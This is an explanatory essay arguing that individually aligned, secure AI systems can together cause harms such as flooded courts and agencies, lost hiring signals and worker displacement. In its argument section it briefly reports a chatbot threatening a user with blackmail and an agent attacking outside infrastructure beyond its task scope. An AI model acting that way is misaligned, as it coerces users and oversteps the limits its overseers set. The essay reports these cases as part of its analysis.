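# Aggregate Harms from AI Systems That Are Individually Aligned and Secure

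## The claim and the terms it rests on

An AI system can do what its user wants, resist every attempt to hack it, and still contribute to a harm that many such systems produce together. For example, a language model that writes a well-tailored job proposal for one freelancer does what its user wants, but once every freelancer has such a model, employers can no longer judge ability from proposals. Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that without that information, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

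Researchers make the same claim about larger harms. Companies that each automate sensibly may together put many people out of work. People who each get good answers from similar chatbots may come to write and think more alike, which researchers call *homogenization*. Power may become concentrated among fewer people even if every system follows its owner's instructions. Most work on AI risk examines one system at a time, so it could miss such harms.

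### Whose goals a system serves

*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) splits the problem in two. It borrows the word *principal* from economics for the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. A traveller who sends a software agent to find a flight is its principal, and so is a bank that uses a model to vet loan applications. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of whoever operates it, regardless of the effect on others. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects.

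Two of their cases show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. The program picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are biased anyway. Direct alignment fails because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommender that successfully maximises user engagement on a social network but also sharply increases political polarisation. He changes nothing when he learns this. The recommender is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but social alignment fails.

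Later in the chapter, Korinek and Balwit describe a version of the case in which the polarisation dismays Mark. The software and its effects are the same, but they treat this version as a failure to work out the principal's goal, because Mark gave the recommender too narrow an account of what he cared about. Direct alignment therefore depends on what the principal wants as well as on what the system does. A principal who cared about everyone equally, and knew what they wanted, would close the gap between direct and social alignment. Few principals are like that, and the argument about aggregate harm assumes ordinary ones, who care somewhat about other people but more about the task at hand.

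Direct alignment is hard because the principal has to work out what she wants and convey it, and the system has to turn that into the right actions. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is in the contacts as Jonathan. Social alignment has the same difficulties and also requires settling what society wants when its members disagree. Korinek and Balwit take their ideal benchmark from welfare economics.

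Earlier definitions often did not specify whose goals a system should be aligned with. Stuart Russell wrote of machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned "with our own", and Brian Christian of models that "do what we want", without making clear who "we" were. Paul Christiano more explicitly defined a system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is direct alignment, and an operator can want things that hurt other people.

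Even after the principal is settled, a developer has to choose an *alignment target*, the general term for whatever a system should be aligned with. The target could be the principal's instructions, intentions or interests. For example, if a traveller asks for the cheapest flight, following her instruction means booking a 4 a.m. departure with two changes, but she probably intended something cheap and bearable, and it might be in her interests to stay at home.

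Direct and social alignment differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Mark's polarisation is one example. Some externalities are welcome, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits many people besides its developer. A *pecuniary externality* works only through prices or wages, as when a shop loses sales to a rival with better software, or wages fall because AI systems have displaced workers. Korinek and Balwit do not want to eliminate all externalities. Two companies that use AI to compete take customers from each other, and society allows this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. An externality is therefore not proof of social misalignment, and calling it a harm always requires a further judgement about what society would accept.

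### Safety, security and structure

A well-secured system resists theft, tampering and manipulation by attackers. Thieves cannot copy the model, for example, and an instruction hidden in a web page does not make a shopping agent act against the shopper's interests. *Safety* is a broader and looser term, meaning roughly that a system does not cause unacceptable harm. Developers mostly assess it model by model. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability, toxicity and refusal behaviour as the usual subjects of these assessments. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is safe in this sense, but the test does not measure what happens to a court or a labour market when everyone has the chatbot.

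This kind of testing looks for a fault in a particular place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the search was too narrow. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of a system, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. An accident is behavior nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person or machine that could have behaved differently.

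Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structure*, the environment and incentives in which people act. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On a prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute this account, but if it is right, the trains ran as their designers intended, nobody misused them, and they contributed to a catastrophe. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a cause is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They say AI's structural effects could include labour displacement, because AI may make capital a more attractive substitute for labour, and monopoly, because AI may favour big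 companies by increasing returns to scale.

A *structural harm* works through incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, without depending on one fault or one wrongdoer. An *aggregate harm* is one that many actions produce together, though none would cause it, or much of it, alone. The two overlap. Warming from fossil fuels is aggregate, since each tankful adds a little, and the total would grow even if nobody's incentives changed. The railways of 1914 are a structural case, but the harm did not come from many tiny contributions. The freelancers' proposals are both, because many letters that are harmless individually together remove the employer's reason to trust letters.

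Mark's recommender is a less clear case of aggregate harm than it looks, because a regulator who wanted to reduce the polarisation would know whose system to change. The freelancers' case has no such system. If one freelancer lost access to the model, employers still could not trust the other proposals, and that freelancer would lose an evening to writing.

Public offices provide another example. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions in which officials or a reputable outside source linked a change in demand on a government service to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Each claimant may have a good case and a helpful assistant, but a court can only hear so many cases. The paper does not estimate how much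 of any surge AI caused. It includes only cases that a credible source had already linked to AI, and demand for public services also changes with policy and the economy. The cases do support the view that such surges are probably widespread, and that in nearly all of them a model produces the text and a person does the rest by hand.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, treats structure as a perspective that an analyst can also take on accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category of risk. Its example, taken from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, an accident with structural causes. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. In the comments,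 the post's author later doubted even this much categorizing, and preferred to say that things go wrong through malice, incompetence and incentives, often mixed. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much of a given harm would remain if every machine worked properly, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

### From policy essay to conference paper

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for policymakers. Among people working on alignment, the idea came up in forum discussions, where Andrew Critch and others distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society. Critch worried that giving everyone a system devoted to them would increase what each person can do without making society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. A sceptic in the same discussions asked why firms and governments could not use well-aligned systems to represent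 their shareholders and citizens. If they could, progress on aligning individual systems might also reduce the problem of aligning AI with society. Critch's point alone does not answer this objection.

Korinek and Balwit named direct and social alignment in 2022, and by 2025 Google DeepMind had written the distinction into its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sets out the company's approach to severe harms from artificial general intelligence. It lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as those that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The paper puts these risks out of scope on the grounds that each often needs its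 own remedy and many call for new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for a developer to address.

The claim then appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in position papers, which argue for a view. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) described risks to political institutions, assuming that the AI systems were aligned with both their users' intentions and human values. In their example, one toxic output is an alignment problem, but a million coherent submissions that break no rule and overwhelm an agency are a different kind of problem. In their conference abstract, they place these risks in the present, with AI that assists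 people more than it replaces them.

### The argument

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each AI system serves its principal faithfully.
2. Each AI system resists attack.
3. What happens to society depends on all the systems and institutions together.
4. Some of the resulting outcomes are harmful although no system fails.

Therefore aligning and securing each system does not suffice to prevent harm.

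The argument assumes that AI systems serve faithfully and resist attack, in order to examine what harms would remain if engineers achieved both goals. Making the argument doesn't require believing either assumption, and today's systems fully meet neither. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, existing systems sometimes behave in ways that conflict with what developers and users intend; an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into AI agents that attacked outside infrastructure during a task. One agent noted that this was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. The paper also cites tests in which detectors of malicious instructions performed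 near chance against attacks that manipulate context.

"Faithfully" has to mean direct alignment, with the target fixed in advance. Otherwise a defender of alignment could answer every example by saying that a truly aligned system would not have contributed to the harm. Großmann argues against this reply with a hypothetical. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later did grave damage. Judged by what anyone could know in 2000, the system would have served its makers well, yet it would count as misaligned under a standard that looks only at consequences. Such a standard makes it true by definition that aligned systems never cause harm, and it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a system.

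The least controversial premise is that outcomes depend on everything together, though it explains how the fourth can be true. *Composition* is the technical term for whether a property of each part carries over to the whole. A machine whose parts are all steel is itself steel, but a machine whose parts are all light may still be too heavy to lift. Großmann argues that alignment does not generally carry over from single systems to groups, or from groups to the society around them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives one reason. When other parties respond to what a system does, the situation changes with every move, and the system can match its specification perfectly while the collective result is bad. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, makes the same point about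 agents that share a finite resource.

This premise is about institutions as much as AI systems. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most floods of requests, either by suppressing demand with fees and rate limits or by adding staff, using AI themselves and redesigning the service. The fastest measures, such as fees, often make it harder for people to get services they are entitled to. The same assistants could cause anything from a nuisance to a crisis, depending on a country's institutions.

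The claim rests mostly on the premise that harm occurs although no system fails, and a critic can dispute either the harm or the absence of failure. In the freelance market, the absence of failure looks sound, because the AI writing tools did what applicants wanted from them. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

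The evidence for the "harmful" half of the claim is more mixed. The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation in which written applications carry no information about ability and everything else stays the same, so they estimate one effect in isolation, not what has since happened on the platform. In that simulation, average wages fall by 5% and workers' overall gains fall by 4%, but employers end up very slightly better off, and the total loss is 1%. The least able applicants do better than before. Calling this result harmful therefore requires saying who is harmed and why their loss should count for more than the other side's gain.

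*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a later draft whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives a parallel example from public rulemaking. An agency checks the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed regulation, so nobody can pose as many people. If AI ghostwriting is widespread, a fluent, well-argued comment no longer shows that its sender knew or cared much about the subject, and officials misread public opinion even though every comment is admissible. The draft is also more careful than the earlier position paper about whether alignment itself contributes to the harm. Some risks, such as sheer volume, persist however well developers align the models. Others, such as opinions becoming more uniform, come partly from the methods developers use to make models safe and agreeable. These are weaker examples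 for the argument, because a critic can reply that the training was at fault.

A single sound example would establish the conclusion, but that alone would not be worth much. Honest and competent bankers are not enough to prevent a recession either. The conclusion's importance depends on how large and likely the harms are, and on whether existing institutions would catch them. The evidence on these questions differs a good deal between jobs, beliefs and power.

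The modest conclusion often comes with a stronger one, that the ideas of alignment, safety and security are themselves defective. Großmann argues for a version of the stronger conclusion. He holds that alignment is not well defined, because human values conflict and change; that nobody can guarantee it in general, even for a fixed target; and that guaranteeing it would not be enough. Only the third claim is the modest conclusion, and it does not depend on the other two, because he argues for it by supposing that a system does satisfy an agreed specification. Shah and colleagues show that a person can accept the modest conclusion and reject the stronger one. They grant that some harms cannot be prevented by fixing any single system, but they keep their definition of misalignment narrow and leave structural risks to a different kind of work. Whether such a narrow definition is defective is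 a separate question.

No real system is fully aligned or fully secure, so no real case fits the argument exactly. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on groups of agents established beforehand that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the extra filings in the German courts may be claims that a model got wrong. The sensible way to use such cases is to ask what harm would remain if the faults were fixed. Fixing the mistaken filings would relieve the courts of some of the extra work, though more reliable help might also bring in more claimants. In the freelance market, fixing the faults would make things worse, because a better model would write everyone a more convincing proposal and employers would learn even less from reading it.

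## How acceptable actions add up to a harm

Reasonable choices added up to bad outcomes long before AI. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers drove, flew or took the bus when that suited them, and relied on the train in bad weather. Each choice made sense, but together they left the railway without enough revenue, and it ended the service. Many of those travellers might have paid something to keep a train in reserve, but nobody offered them that choice, because they bought tickets one journey at a time.

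Small decisions can add up to a harm in at least four ways. People may compete for something limited, make the same choice at the same time, push a system past a threshold, or stop needing someone who was protected by being needed. One case often involves several of these.

Acceptable actions can add up to a harm when AI assistants compete for a shared resource. For example, a clinic might release 50 appointments at eight each morning. A patient whose assistant rings at one second past eight gets in ahead of people dialling by hand. Once most patients have such an assistant, the clinic still has 50 appointments, but the line jams and anyone without an assistant rarely gets through.

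Choices that are acceptable individually can do harm when many agents make the same one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding among trading agents in its scenario of an AI-run electricity grid. In a simple version, 100,000 homes each have an agent that charges the household battery when power is cheapest. If the agents share a forecast, they all start charging at 2 a.m., and demand peaks in the hour that was forecast to be cheapest. If their forecasts differed, demand would be spread over the night. People's beliefs can converge in a similar way when they consult similar chatbots.

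When a system has thresholds and feedback loops, the same act can be harmless at one time and ruinous at another. A bank that keeps 10% of its deposits in cash can pay out 9% of them without trouble. At 11%, it has to sell assets quickly and at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a good reason to withdraw their money too. An AI assistant that moves its owner's savings at the first bad news serves her well, but if every depositor has such an assistant, the bank has less time to recover.

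People can also lose a protection that nobody designed. A hospital that cannot run a night shift without experienced nurses has to listen when they call the shift unsafe. If it buys monitoring software that lets it run the shift with fewer of them, it has less reason to listen. A nurse there can still threaten to move to a hospital that needs her, but only until the other hospitals buy the software too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that governments will likewise come to depend less on their citizens.

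### A thousand groups and one agency

American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take comments from the public and respond to every significant one when they issue the final rule, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog explains. Officials' reading time is therefore a shared resource, and it can run short when comments take little effort to write.

Suppose an agency has 10,500 units of effort for handling comments on one rule. Sorting a comment takes 0.05 units and reading it takes 1. A thousand groups send only 10 comments each, because a comment takes someone an evening to write. Sorting all 10,000 comments takes 500 units and reading them takes 10,000, so the agency gets through everything.

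Now suppose every group has an AI assistant that can help it write 100 comments with almost no effort. The comments are honest, and each makes a point the group believes. When the agency cannot read every comment, it sorts them all and reads a random selection. If one group sends 100 and the rest still send 10, the agency reads about 99 of that group's comments. If every group sends 100, sorting uses 5,000 units of effort, which leaves enough to read 5,500 comments, or an average of 5.5 from each group. If one group then goes back to sending 10, the expected number of its comments that the agency reads falls to about 0.55.

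| What the other 999 groups send | Comments read if this group sends 10 | Comments read if this group sends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 10 | 99 |
| About half send 10, half send 100 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 100 each | 0.55 | 5.5 |

Sending 100 comments is better in every row. If a group sends *n* comments and the others send *M* in total, the agency reads *n* × (10,500 / (*n* + *M*) − 0.05) of the group's comments, as long as it cannot read everything. Going from 10 to 100 multiplies *n* by ten but barely changes the part in brackets, because one group among a thousand adds less than 1% to the total. The agency therefore reads almost ten times as many of the group's comments, whatever the other groups do.

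All the groups end up worse off, with 5.5 readings each instead of 10, and none can get back to 10 by acting alone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a congestion game, in which each sender does best by submitting more, which slows the channel for everyone. If the groups could go beyond 100, the same reasoning would lead each to submit about 210 comments. Sorting would then take nearly all of the agency's effort, and officials would read almost nothing.

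The example requires neither a faulty assistant nor an attacker. If one assistant stopped at ten while the others carried on, its group would lose nine-tenths of its readings, and a principal could reasonably call that assistant faulty.

The example assumes that sorting comments reduces the number the agency can read. Otherwise, the agency could read 10,500 comments however many arrived, and each group would get 10.5 readings for its hundred comments. The example also assumes that groups gain from each extra reading. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law focuses on the substance of the unique arguments and does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. On that view, a hundred versions of one argument should count once, and a group gains from extra comments only if they make different points or if it wants the headlines that a large count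 attracts.

However, AI assistance makes repetition harder to discard. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies have software that groups comments by similar wording, and that more varied comments would strain it. An official would then have to read much further into each comment to see that it repeats another. The example holds the sorting cost fixed at 0.05, but it would probably rise with the number of comments.

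### Good writing as a clue

An agency that can read only 5,500 of 100,000 comments would want those from people who know most about the subject or care most about the outcome. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that once AI help is common, good writing is no longer strong evidence of knowledge or concern, even if the agency has verified every sender's identity.

The best measurements of this effect come from hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, the platform in Galdin and Silbert's research, after it gave some members a button that writes a tailored cover letter. They analysed more than 5 million bids over eight months of 2023. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance that an employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could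 not tell them apart from the others, so freelancers who still wrote every letter themselves lost part of the benefit of doing so.

Employers adapted by giving more weight to the platform's reputation score, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That may favour established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, and caution that this may not hold over a longer period. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers lose the letters and have little else to go on, whereas real employers found a partial substitute within months.

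AI does not inevitably cause a loss of information. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study by the economist Bo Cowgill, covers both possibilities. According to an interview about the paper, the outcome depends on conditions, and AI can sometimes reveal skill more clearly. The older signals were also imperfect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which covers nearly 7,500 applications to one graduate programme in public policy, notes that applicants often had help from teachers and mentors before they had it from AI.

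### Evidence from agencies, courts and journals

There is little evidence so far that AI is flooding American rulemaking with comments, although the worry about such floods is most familiar there. Marcum and Paine, both former federal officials, report that comments on a rule rarely reach 100,000. Two recent proposals did reach that number, one on research grants and one on the census, but both departed sharply from earlier policy, which could explain the response without AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector flagged very few of the comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments, so this is weak evidence either way.

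Agencies also received floods of comments before language models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* describes a rulemaking in which a single submitter sent more than seven million comments. Some floods are dishonest. According to Planning Magazine, a southern California air-quality agency contacted about 175 people whose names were on suspicious emails, and three of the five who replied said they had not sent them. Better identity checks could stop that kind of abuse, but they would not reduce the number of comments from the thousand honest groups.

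Courts provide stronger evidence. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. The share brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. That share had been almost flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year, and the pattern held after controlling for the pandemic. Cases without a lawyer for the plaintiff increased from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, while the total caseload grew by only 2.9%.

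Cohen-Sasson could not observe who used AI and does not claim that AI caused the rise. Features of the text, such as unusually even sentence lengths, suggest that AI helped draft about 14% of the free-form complaints in two large categories. That estimate subtracts the rate at which older complaints showed the same features. These complaints cited more law than the others but did no better. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints and 53.6% of the others.

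Not all these filings should count as harm, because a filing that adds to the court's work also gives a plaintiff access to the court. Serial litigants do not explain the complaints that looked AI-written, since nearly 80% of them came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for a plaintiff who loses, and that if the rate of wins holds steady, more filings mean more wins.

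The international cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected are similar. Most involve ordinary people acting in good faith, and the strain so far is moderate. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The more serious cases were in services that had coped mainly because applying was difficult, such as those handling civil claims and objections to tax valuations. Officials there had never needed to limit the length or number of submissions, because the effort of writing them kept both down.

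The evidence on academic publishing is weaker. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) reports a sharp rise in submissions to leading computer science conferences, with AI writing tools "widely suspected" of adding to it. But the field has also grown, so these figures support little more than suspicion. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan lists 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made easier, from grant proposals to insurance claims, and warns that some of the evidence is thin or comes from interested parties. For many of the 50, nobody has yet measured the harm.

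### Whether anyone does wrong

Suppose one group in the comment example goes from 10 comments to 100 while the rest stay at 10. Each of the other 999 groups loses less than a tenth of a reading, which it would never notice, but together they lose about 94 readings. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is wrong to act this way.

Derek Parfit gave the classic case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up the current on that victim's machine a thousand times, in steps too small to feel, until the pain is severe. They then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by a single step. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit held that they act just as wrongly as before. In the writer Julian Sanchez's summary, we have to ask both what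 an action does in isolation and whether it belongs to a pattern of conduct that does harm in the aggregate.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit makes it look easy to trace the causes of a harm and to assign responsibility for single acts from the total effect of many. This is easy in the case of a thousand torturers pressing buttons but much harder with court filings, where researchers cannot yet say how much of a surge AI caused. The torturers also want their victims to suffer, whereas a group commenting on a rule wants officials to hear its case. Parfit's verdict on the torturers therefore does not automatically apply to the group or to the user of an AI assistant.

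Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, questioned whether an act can make no difference. He argued that if a thousand torturers each take one step in moving a victim from comfort to agony, some step must make a difference that the victim could report. No torturer knows whether his own step does, so each risks doing real harm. In another of Kagan's examples, a shop orders a new crate of 25 chickens for every 25 it sells. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for a whole crate. A shopper who does not know the count can expect to add one chicken on average.

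Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that a gradual change need not contain such a step. Someone looking along a row of colours that shade from red to orange has to stop saying "red" somewhere, but the patch where she stops need not differ from its neighbour in any way that matters. Likewise, a victim's report of pain could change at a step that did not make the pain worse. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has raised a more practical problem, which *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) takes up. Supply chains contain buffers, such as stock that a shop throws away unsold, so a shopper may have good reason to think her purchase is far from a threshold. Her expected effect would then be well below the average.

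A defender of Kagan can answer, as *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) does, that such cases must be misdescribed, because either many of the acts each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky, and also mentions people who accept that nobody in these cases does wrong and that the outcome is merely unfortunate.

The answer seems to depend on how the harm comes about. The comment example fits Kagan's account because the agency reads whole comments, so a loss of a tenth of a reading means roughly a one-in-ten chance that officials miss a comment they would otherwise have read. The bank run also fits, since one particular withdrawal will force a sale. The freelancers' letters are harder to fit, because employers learn to distrust tailored letters from seeing thousands of them, and it is difficult to believe that any particular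 letter made the difference.

People also respond to what others are already doing. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm regardless, a lone refusal achieves nothing and morality should not demand it. In the agency example, however, a lone refusal does help others. When every group is sending 100 comments, one that goes back to 10 gives up about 5 readings of its own, and the other groups gain between 9 and 10 in total. A group that gave everyone's comments equal weight would therefore hold back even if no other group did. Ordinary groups care more about their own comments, and a directly aligned assistant will help them act on that preference.

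In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer takes over the building. Sandy can find nothing affordable near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and settles for a small flat about forty-five minutes' drive away. She then cannot pay the deposit of several months' rent, and she faces homelessness. The landlords, the agents and her employer have all followed the law and accepted practice. Young called this structural injustice and argued that blame is the wrong response to it. In her view, everyone whose ordinary actions contribute to it shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to join with others.

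By these standards, a company that supplies the writing assistant to all thousand groups should do more than any one of them, since it can see the whole pattern and has the resources to act on it. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that the account is too lenient, because someone who ignored a responsibility last year deserves some blame this year. That seems right, and it means that a developer deserves some blame if it knows about the flood and ignores its responsibility to act. But the claim about aligned AI requires only that there is a harm, so it can hold under any of these answers, even if nobody did wrong.

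### When self-interest adds up to a benefit

Self-interested acts can also add up to a benefit, so a result isn't shown to be harmful just because no one planned it and everyone acted for their own ends. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that we owe our dinner to the baker's regard for his own interest, and people in a large city eat every day although no one plans the city's meals. Scientists who compete for credit publish results that everyone else can check and use.

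The difference is largely whether people bear the burdens their actions place on others. A baker who wants more flour has to pay for it, and the price rises when flour is scarce. In the comment example, the first group to go from 10 comments to 100 takes about 94 readings from other groups and pays nothing for them. The effort of writing used to limit comments as a price would, but it did so poorly. It kept out people who had a strong case but no free time, and it didn't reflect the monetary value of officials' time.

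The outcome also depends on how others respond. When bread is expensive, more people bake it and the price falls, but when a bank looks weak, depositors leave and make it weaker. AI agents that react faster could speed up either process, so speed alone does not determine whether the result is good. With the batteries, varied forecasts help because the agents do not all make the same mistake at once.

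Prices do not remove the problem of lost information, and the result can depend on how workers' costs relate to their ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more able freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so when employers can no longer judge ability and hire more on price, able workers lose out. If the most able workers had also been the cheapest, hiring on price alone would have produced efficient matches, and losing the information in the letters would have done little harm.

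How researchers use AI assistants depends on what they are rewarded for. A researcher who gets credit for reproducible results has a reason to use an assistant to check them. If hiring committees count papers instead, that researcher has a reason to use the assistant to write more papers, and the committees will soon have more of them to count.

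## Displacement of workers

Suppose an insurer employs 12 clerks to process claims and pays each $50,000 a year. To process claims more cheaply, it buys an AI system that can do each clerk's work for $30,000. The system is accurate, obeys the law and doesn't leak files. The insurer keeps two clerks for difficult claims and lays off the other ten. The system has done what its principal, the insurer, wanted, and the harm falls on ten people it was never acting for. A less reliable system would have left more of them in work, because someone would have had to correct its mistakes.

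Displacement can also harm people who never worked at the insurer. The company might keep all 12 clerks but stop replacing those who retire. A school leaver who would have started as a clerk there then applies for something else, and never learns that she missed this job.

### Whether a lost wage is a harm

The clerk's loss is a pecuniary externality, because it reaches her only through the market for her work. Economists usually see no reason to prevent such effects, since one side gains what the other loses. If the going wage for clerks drops by 5, each clerk loses 5 and her employer saves 5.

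Replacing a clerk can even produce an overall gain. If she finds another job at 45, and that pay reflects what her work there is worth, she loses 5 and the insurer saves 20, for a total gain of 15. The insurer could compensate her in full and still keep a gain. If insurers compete, much of the gain will go to customers through lower premiums. The standard argument doesn't require anyone to compensate her, so the total can grow even if she ends up worse off. Societies have generally accepted losses like hers, including those of lift attendants, whose jobs few people now want to restore.

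This argument assumes that people can insure against such losses, which they mostly can't. The clerk can insure her house, but no company will insure the value of her occupation. If she also can't borrow against her future earnings, she might take the first job she finds when she would do better to retrain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a result by Beraja and Zorzi that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow freely while they move between jobs. That holds even if only one firm automates.

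The argument also depends on the clerk finding work reasonably soon. If she never works again and gains nothing from the free time, she loses 50 while the insurer saves 20, so the total falls by 30. In a textbook labour market she would offer to stay for slightly less than 30 and the insurer would accept, but employers rarely cut pay that far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. A clerk's chance of finding work depends a good deal on how many firms automate at once. If one insurer lays off ten clerks, they can apply to other insurers. If every insurer buys the same system in the same year, thousands of clerks apply for the same few jobs, even though each insurer laid off only ten.

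When workers have bargaining power, automation can also save a firm money while making the economy as a whole worse off. Suppose a union has won its members a wage of 50, and their next best jobs would pay 40. Replacing a member with an AI system that costs 45 saves the firm 5, but the worker loses 10. The economy loses 5 overall, because it spends 45 on work that a person could have done by giving up a job worth 40. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation may disproportionately target tasks like this, where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Workers who keep their jobs can also lose bargaining power, like the nurses whose hospital bought monitoring software. Losing bargaining power may also reduce workers' political leverage.

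Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, attributed such harms to people developing and using AI to strengthen companies and governments against workers and citizens. He doubted that more competition would be enough to contain them. He acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial.

### Firms that share their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a case in which displacement hurts firms as well as workers. In their model, workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker reduces other firms' sales.

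Suppose 100 firms sell to each other's workers. Each can save 20 by replacing one worker, who earns 50, with an AI system that costs 30. Each replaced worker then spends 50 less, spread evenly across the firms, so every firm loses 0.5 in sales. A firm that replaces a worker gains 19.5 if no other firm does, but if all 100 do, each saves 20 and loses 50 in sales, which leaves it 30 worse off.

Every firm can foresee this and will still replace its worker, because doing so leaves it 19.5 better off whatever the others do. Once 40 firms have replaced their workers, those 40 have no net gain and the other 60 have each lost 20. An agreement not to replace workers would help everyone, but each firm would still gain 19.5 by breaking it, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation over voluntary restraint.

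More competition makes the problem worse. A firm with the whole market would bear the full loss of 50 and keep its worker. With two firms, each bears 25, which is still more than it would save by automating. With three, each bears less than 17, which is below the saving, so they all automate.

The example assumes that nobody earns the lost 50 again or spends it on these firms' products. If each displaced worker finds a job that pays 30, spending falls by only 20 per worker, and the firms break even when they all act. If the new job pays 40, every firm gains 10, but each displaced worker still loses 10.

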